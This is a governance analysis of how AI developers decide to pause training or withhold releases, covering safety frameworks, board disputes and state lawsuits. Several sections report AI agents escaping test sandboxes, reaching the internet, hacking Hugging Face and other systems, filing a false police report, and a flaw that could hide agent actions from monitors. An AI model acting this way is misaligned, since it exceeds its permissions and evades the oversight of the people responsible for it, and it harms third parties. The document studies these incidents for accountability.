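Even the duty to get an external review may not have started. It applies when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic published a report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the threshold. The November finding was about future models, so the duty may begin only when one of them is ready.

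Outsiders also lack the evidence to check the finding, because Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the reasons for the speedup would help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on Anthropic and one outside group.

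At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". Until it formalizes them, the managers who began the pause can end it unless the board objects.

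### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies describe their decision paths more briefly. In their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since, every named decision-maker is inside management.

At Google, the cyberattack finding could show that the model had reached a "critical capability level". One of Google's internal councils would then have to accept a safety case before the company could make the model generally available. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are especially good at AI research. If a model's only dangerous capability was hacking, the reviews might not cover it until release.

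Meta's February 2025 framework is more direct about training. It requires development to stop if a model reaches the critical risk level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. A model at the high level may stay in development, but Meta must not release it. Senior decision-makers judge which level applies, and Zuckerberg can overrule them.

xAI's 2025 framework makes "risk owners" on its staff responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. They may have the authority to act quickly when something goes wrong, but Musk can overrule them.

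### How to change a rule instead of breaking it

A company that doesn't want to follow one of its safety rules can often amend the rule and still comply with its policy, even though the original safeguard is gone. Companies also have good reasons to amend these rules, because the technology changes quickly and the first versions were bound to contain mistakes.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has changed a safety rule to improve it or to loosen it. A small example is Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which required a round of testing every three months. The company finished one round three days late, and it changed the interval to six months in the next version. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the lapse and explained that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be right, but the change also made the deadline much easier to meet.

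OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI wrote that document to show how it meets legal requirements, which suggests that the law can bring back a risk category that a company has dropped from its voluntary rules.

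Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the clearest example of a developer changing a rule about stopping. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level.

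| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following" alone |
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Pause | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| If Anthropic is ahead | Pause all the same | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

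Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, already allowed some flexibility. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, Anthropic could use other means to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were ready. It had to reach that level whatever its competitors did, a condition that version 3.0 removed.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. When version 3.0 took effect, the directors the trust had appointed could not outvote those the founders and investors had chosen. The trust's directors gained a majority seven weeks later, when the trust appointed another director.

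Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

One objection is that every developer can use the same argument. OpenAI could refuse to pause because Anthropic hasn't, and Google because OpenAI hasn't. All three might prefer that everyone slow down, yet none would do so. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong protections is meant to help, but the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

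The timing of the change also looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it dropped the general commitment to pause. There is no proof that one led to the other. Still, a promise to pause is most valuable when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic was approaching that point when it dropped the commitment.

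Amodei hopes that Anthropic can use its position as a leading company to pull competitors towards better safety practices. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI, and that even its own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic could do more harm than good by staying at the frontier.

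In Anthropic's favour, an overly strict promise can also fail. Managers who believed that pausing alone would be harmful might have avoided a pause by deciding that no model had crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, they can admit that a model is dangerous and explain why they want to continue. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risks in its Risk Report, even when rivals pose them too. Later amendments have given the trust more influence. Version 3.2, for example, gave it the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

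Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants, as it made clear in version 3.1. Its release pause in November 2026 shows that it will sometimes hold back without waiting for everyone else. This doesn't fully contradict its argument, because a company can withhold a model from customers and continue its research. But managers had to stop in certain circumstances under the old policy, and now they can mostly choose. The critics are right that this makes a safety review less binding, even if Anthropic's reports are now more informative.

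The replacement goals are also easier to change. Anthropic lists them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, so outsiders can at least see what they were. One archived goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Claude's safeguards as well as the company's bug bounty participants do. Anthropic reported completing it in October 2026, almost three months early.

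### Where someone else can stop the next step

Managers make the first decision at all five developers. The last three columns of the table show who else has a specific power to stop each step, not counting a board's ordinary power to overrule managers.

| Developer | Managers who decide | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman or his delegate | Possibly the Safety and Security Committee | Possibly the Safety and Security Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
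| Anthropic | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Board or trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board or trust, on the same condition | Board or trust, on the same condition |
| Google DeepMind | Google's internal councils and executives | Nobody known | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| Meta | Senior managers, and ultimately Zuckerberg | Nobody known | Nobody known | Nobody known |
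| xAI | Risk owners, and ultimately Musk | Nobody known | Nobody known | Nobody known |

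## What happened when safety and commercial interests collided

OpenAI's safety committee has formal authority to stop a release, and Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the company's board. Few disputes have tested powers like these. The best-documented one began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit with six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board (Business Standard, *OpenAI drops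 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*). Any four directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's permission.

Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman as chief executive. They also removed him from the board and Brockman as its chair, and Brockman resigned the same day. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. This hurt them over the next few days, because they never gave staff and investors a convincing reason when asked.

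Many employees had a lot of money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Money probably doesn't explain the whole revolt, since many also trusted Altman more than a board they hardly knew.

On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. Microsoft also offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

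The threat was credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that OpenAI trained its models on. If the staff had moved, much of their work could have continued inside a conventional company with no nonprofit above it, and the directors would have kept their full legal power over an organisation with almost no employees.

According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been legally correct, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors. But destroying the company would have done little for safety if its employees had gone on to build the same models at Microsoft.

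OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on 21 November, four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. The employees' share sale went ahead. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

Commentators disagree about who defeated the board. MIT Technology Review's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), an opinion piece, gives Microsoft most of the credit and concludes that "those with the money make the rules". *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, also points to "an irreplaceable labor force". The staff probably mattered more than Microsoft, which had no vote. OpenAI might in time have found another investor, but it could not have replaced hundreds of researchers in a week.

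That weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to Time. But directors elected by Anthropic's trust can dismiss the chief executive, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

### Whether the dismissal was about safety

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They judged that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check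 the evidence behind the findings.

Toner gave a somewhat different account in May 2024, saying on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. This contradicts the review less directly than it seems to, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells her about safety without objecting to any particular model. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, which summarises a legal paper, describes the dismissal as "apparently in part for safety-related reasons".

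The paper uses the case to challenge the common criticism that boards and trusts that protect a mission will do too little. It argues that they may also do too much and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Its other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever overrode them the next year and enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently.

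OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they intended, since Altman returned and most of them left. The comparison is a good warning against acting suddenly without an explanation or staff support. It applies much less to a committee that asks for three more weeks of testing, because few engineers would resign over that.

### GPT-4 in India

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India using an early form of GPT-4. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023.

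*The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that the joint board had not approved the test, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that small tests had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said approval came later.

Microsoft was in a hurry to add AI to Bing, and no reviewer delayed its decision. A review that begins after a test has started cannot prevent harm the test has already done. The case also shows how hard it is to bind a business partner that already has a copy of the model, since OpenAI's staff could object but could not switch off a model running on Microsoft's computers.

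OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. It also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. If this is right, then a year before they dismissed Altman, the directors had a specific reason to doubt what managers told them about safety reviews.

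### The tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported employees' complaints that the safety team had only about a week for its tests. They said managers had already fixed the launch date, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

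Both accounts could be true. The testers may have finished every planned test and still had no time to investigate an odd result. No test is publicly known to have produced a finding that managers then rejected, so the case is better evidence that a launch date can limit what a review finds than that managers overruled one. OpenAI did not delay the launch, and the model stayed on the market.

PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term AI risks with Sutskever, resigned that month and accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Two weeks after the GPT-4o launch, it created the Safety and Security Committee, at first only to advise the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), in September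 the committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter.

### OpenAI pauses training twice

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of the restricted environments where their developers were training or testing them, and some gained access to other organisations' systems.

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI first suspended the use of its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

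OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the model. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

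Of these cases, the Astra slowdown comes closest to a safety framework working as written. OpenAI's own tests produced a worrying result, a published rule specified what should follow, and the company slowed down before release. No outside body is known to have ordered the slowdown, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily".

OpenAI had intended to add specific safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but it hadn't done so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was therefore improvising. This made the pause much easier to end, because OpenAI was choosing the conditions for restarting while its researchers waited to do so.

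The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did disclose one continuing expense, a new monitoring system that it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing as the workloads it monitors.

One new rule could stay in force after the pause ends. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Employees can therefore stop a run before a senior manager has considered what the delay will cost. But OpenAI set the rule itself, and managers can change it or restart the run afterwards.

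According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after warning about the model.

OpenAI paused again later that month, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

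The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped some restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause evidently did some good, since at least some of these flaws would otherwise have stayed open.

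But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, and it didn't disclose the restart until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had just reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

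### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not go ahead with the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont traces the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

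The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before and planned to release more soon. OpenAI therefore still had new models to sell, which made scrapping this one much less costly.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model or dropped it. Jain also referred to an "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users. She said the company wanted its internal development to be safe too, but her statement doesn't establish that OpenAI also bars staff from using a model that fails the test for customers.

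### Anthropic and Meta hold back too

Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks, it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The pause affected only part of its training, so it probably cost less than stopping a whole run would have.

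Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models, announced at the end of November, looks more expensive. The company had listed on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and its new shareholders had paid a high price partly because they expected better models. Those shareholders could not force a release because of the founders' votes and the trust. Supporters of the structure had hoped for this result, although Amodei might have made the same choice without it.

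Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. The public doesn't know what the delay cost or whether anyone at Meta had argued against it.

### Whether the committee or the trust acted

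OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation into the July incident. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. Neither the committee nor the full board of the OpenAI Foundation is publicly known to have ordered the training pauses, held back GPT-6.1 Astra or approved the restarts.

The committee did act on other occasions. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and these remain the only confirmed cases of a separate reviewer at a frontier developer holding up a release. Fear of a scandal over that summer's incidents can't explain the requests, because the incidents weren't yet public when he testified. He didn't say when the delays happened. The committee had existed since 2024, so they may have come before the October 2025 restructuring gave it its current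 contractual rights.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor its board is publicly known to have forced any of the pauses, but either may have acted privately. A director might have asked Amodei for a halt, and he might have agreed without a vote. The trust's existence might also make managers more careful, but this could leave no public record, so an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a trust that does nothing.

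### Comparing the structures

| Structure | Case | Who apparently decided | Did a reviewer or outside body force it? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI as a capped-profit company | GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | No | The test went ahead |
| OpenAI as a capped-profit company | Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Nonprofit's board | No, though staff and investors forced its reversal | Altman returned after four days |
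| OpenAI as a capped-profit company | Short testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's managers | No | The release went ahead |
| OpenAI, before or after its restructuring | Two model delays, dates unknown | Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Length unknown |
| OpenAI as a PBC under a foundation | Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI's managers | Not known | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI as a PBC under a foundation | Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI's managers | Not known | 11 days |
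| OpenAI as a PBC under a foundation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's managers | Not known | No release as planned |
| Anthropic, a PBC with a trust | Halt to some tests and training, August 2026 | Anthropic's managers | Not known | Several weeks for training |
| Anthropic, a PBC with a trust and founder votes | Pause on general releases, November 2026 | Anthropic's managers | Not known | End date unknown |
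| Meta, under founder control | Delay of a Muse model, 2026 | Meta's managers | Not known | Length unknown |

The table's ten cases at three companies are far too few to show whether restructuring made OpenAI more careful. Its models also became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, which might have led a company that had never paused before to do so in 2026 under any structure.

The companies were also under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general had announced an investigation of OpenAI by early September. Three companies with different structures all held something back within a few months, so the incidents and the publicity are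 a more likely cause than their charters. Meta also delayed a model, although it has neither a trust nor a controlling nonprofit.

The absence of Google DeepMind and xAI from the table doesn't show that they were more reckless. They may have had fewer incidents, or delayed a model without announcing it. Companies get credit for caution only if they disclose it, so the public record probably favours developers that like to talk about safety.

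Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and employees who correct a misleading one take a risk. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, discusses OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in late 2026. He considers the reasons the researchers say they were given weak. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust but would not explain it. Wiblin also cites *The Wall Street Journal*, which suggests that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate to tell a journalist that a pause ended too early.

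### Do all the structures yield to the market?

Lévesque, writing in November 2026 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that the leading AI companies all need ever more capital and end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

The record up to July 2026 gives her argument considerable support. Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval, OpenAI fitted its safety tests around a launch date, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+. The four companies that weakened their commitments have very different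 owners and boards, so this pattern supports her argument better than any single scandal does.

The delays later in 2026 are harder to reconcile with Lévesque's claim about "any tensions". OpenAI stopped valuable training runs and withheld a finished model on the eve of its conference. Anthropic announced its release pause after Lévesque's report came out, when it had new shareholders to satisfy. If her claim covers every tension, these decisions are evidence against it.

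A skeptic could argue that the companies were still protecting their profits. A model that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A conventional company that cared only about money might also have paused for a few weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled only 25 days, and both times it resumed once it judged its own repairs good enough.

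This reply is persuasive for the training pauses, which followed embarrassing failures, but weaker for Anthropic's release pause, whose commercial benefit is less obvious. It also makes the claim difficult to disprove, since almost any precaution can look profitable if the disaster it prevents is bad enough. A fairer test would be a delay that cost a lot, followed no public incident and was not what the managers wanted.

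None of the known cases clearly meets that standard. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested might come closest on the first two points, but Kolter says nobody at OpenAI resisted them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its authority. That disclosure would at least show whether the delays were expensive.

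## Who outside the company can enforce its safety promises

A state attorney general can demand documents, and a court can order a company to change how it trains its models. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court for such an order against OpenAI. A campaign group can ask OpenAI how its safety committee has used its authority, but can't make it answer.

### What attorneys general can learn and demand

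Attorneys general supervise charities because a charity has no owners who could complain if its directors abandon its purpose. OpenAI is the only main developer controlled by a charity, so Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX don't face this kind of supervision.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum of October 2025, OpenAI must notify him before it weakens the control of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The 21-day waiting period starts only when the notice includes all the material facts. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must also be available to meet his staff twice a year, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least annually. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that the first report would soon be due and asked OpenAI to explain in it how the safety committee had learned of that summer's incidents.

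Bonta's office is unlikely to learn of a dangerous model in time through these rights. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations, but the memorandum doesn't specifically require the company to report a safety incident or a planned training run.

If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, Bonta can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He consented to the recapitalisation on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate, so if it was false, he could also argue that his consent no longer binds him. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo an exchange of shares that investors have relied on for a year. OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum on its own, since both sides must agree to end it.

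Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a similar right to advance notice of major governance changes, according to Mondaq. She and Bonta wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", MLex reported. If they are right, a reckless release could violate charity law even where no AI statute forbids it, though no court has tested this argument.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

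California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He then served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

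The state makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while knowingly running dangerous ones in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The second claim is that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments.

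OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, even an official with subpoena power could not get a full list of incidents before suing.

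OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has encountered (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The second point is partly fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

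The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

An injunction would matter more for safety reviews. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to train models with strong hacking abilities until it has working monitors. Such an order would bind Altman even if the safety committee disagreed. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

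Neither claim depends on OpenAI's nonprofit or its memorandum, so California could bring the same kind of case against a founder-controlled company. Other officials have also relied on laws that apply to any business:

- Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such suit by a state.
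- By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users.
- Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in asking OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, served formal demands for documents on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the *OpenAI Report Card* notes.

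The ChatGPT lawsuits concern harm to people who use a released product, and could at most make OpenAI more careful about later releases. The FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit also cover testing before release.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose as a private citizen. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, and later added Microsoft. He mainly claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation towards profit and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them.

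OpenAI's lawyers answered that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that building advanced AI required far more money than donations could provide. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case.

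The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The court found that Musk knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's move towards profit years before he sued. It therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains.

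Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so. xAI did file an appeal in 2026, but in a separate case about data centre trade secrets.

The verdict leaves open whether a donor can enforce a nonprofit's purpose. That is usually the job of attorneys general, though a donor who attached binding conditions to a gift may have a claim. Musk had also made California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a party to the case, but in early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, partly under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private suits in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). An attorney general can therefore decline to act, and a donor can do little to compel him.

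Musk's defeat also shows how hard it is for private plaintiffs to time a suit. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, when it had almost no profits to fight over. A donor who sued then would have struggled to show any harm, while one who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the filing deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so he can wait much longer for evidence.

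The trial revealed information that OpenAI hadn't volunteered, including Microsoft's profit target and Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models. A lawsuit can help outsiders judge a company's structure even if the plaintiff loses.

### Nonprofits sue five developers

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued units of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote count data. The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages.

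California's rules make this harder for them than for Bonta. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, while the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the practice. These four could win an injunction against developers with very different owners, but if they can't prove a loss of their own, the court may never consider whether the companies' testing was safe.

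### When shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation

Only shareholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance competing interests. Delaware requires the plaintiffs to hold, between them, at least 2% of a private company's outstanding shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such suits much easier to start. Before it, plaintiffs needed 2% of the company, worth $19.3 billion at its May 2026 private valuation of $965 billion, which only a very large investor could hold. Now they need $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, and 200 people with $10,000 each could pool their holdings to reach it. OpenAI Group is still private, so plaintiffs would need 2% of its stock, worth about $17 billion at its April 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

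The lower threshold doesn't make a suit much easier to win, because the law's safe harbour still protects nearly any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest. Even if those directors balanced competing interests very badly, they would probably not have to pay damages. Delaware law doesn't treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty by a director without a conflict, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Charters also commonly shield directors from paying damages for lesser mistakes.

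A shareholder would also have trouble learning about the decision. If managers continued a training run without telling the board, a court might have no board decision to examine. If the board did discuss the run, the shareholder would need its records, and the run could be over before a judge read them.

These suits don't necessarily favour safety, either. A charity that owned $2 million of Anthropic stock could complain that the directors had ignored a dangerous finding, but a hedge fund could use the same law to complain that they had paused releases for too long. The safe harbour would probably protect the directors in both cases.

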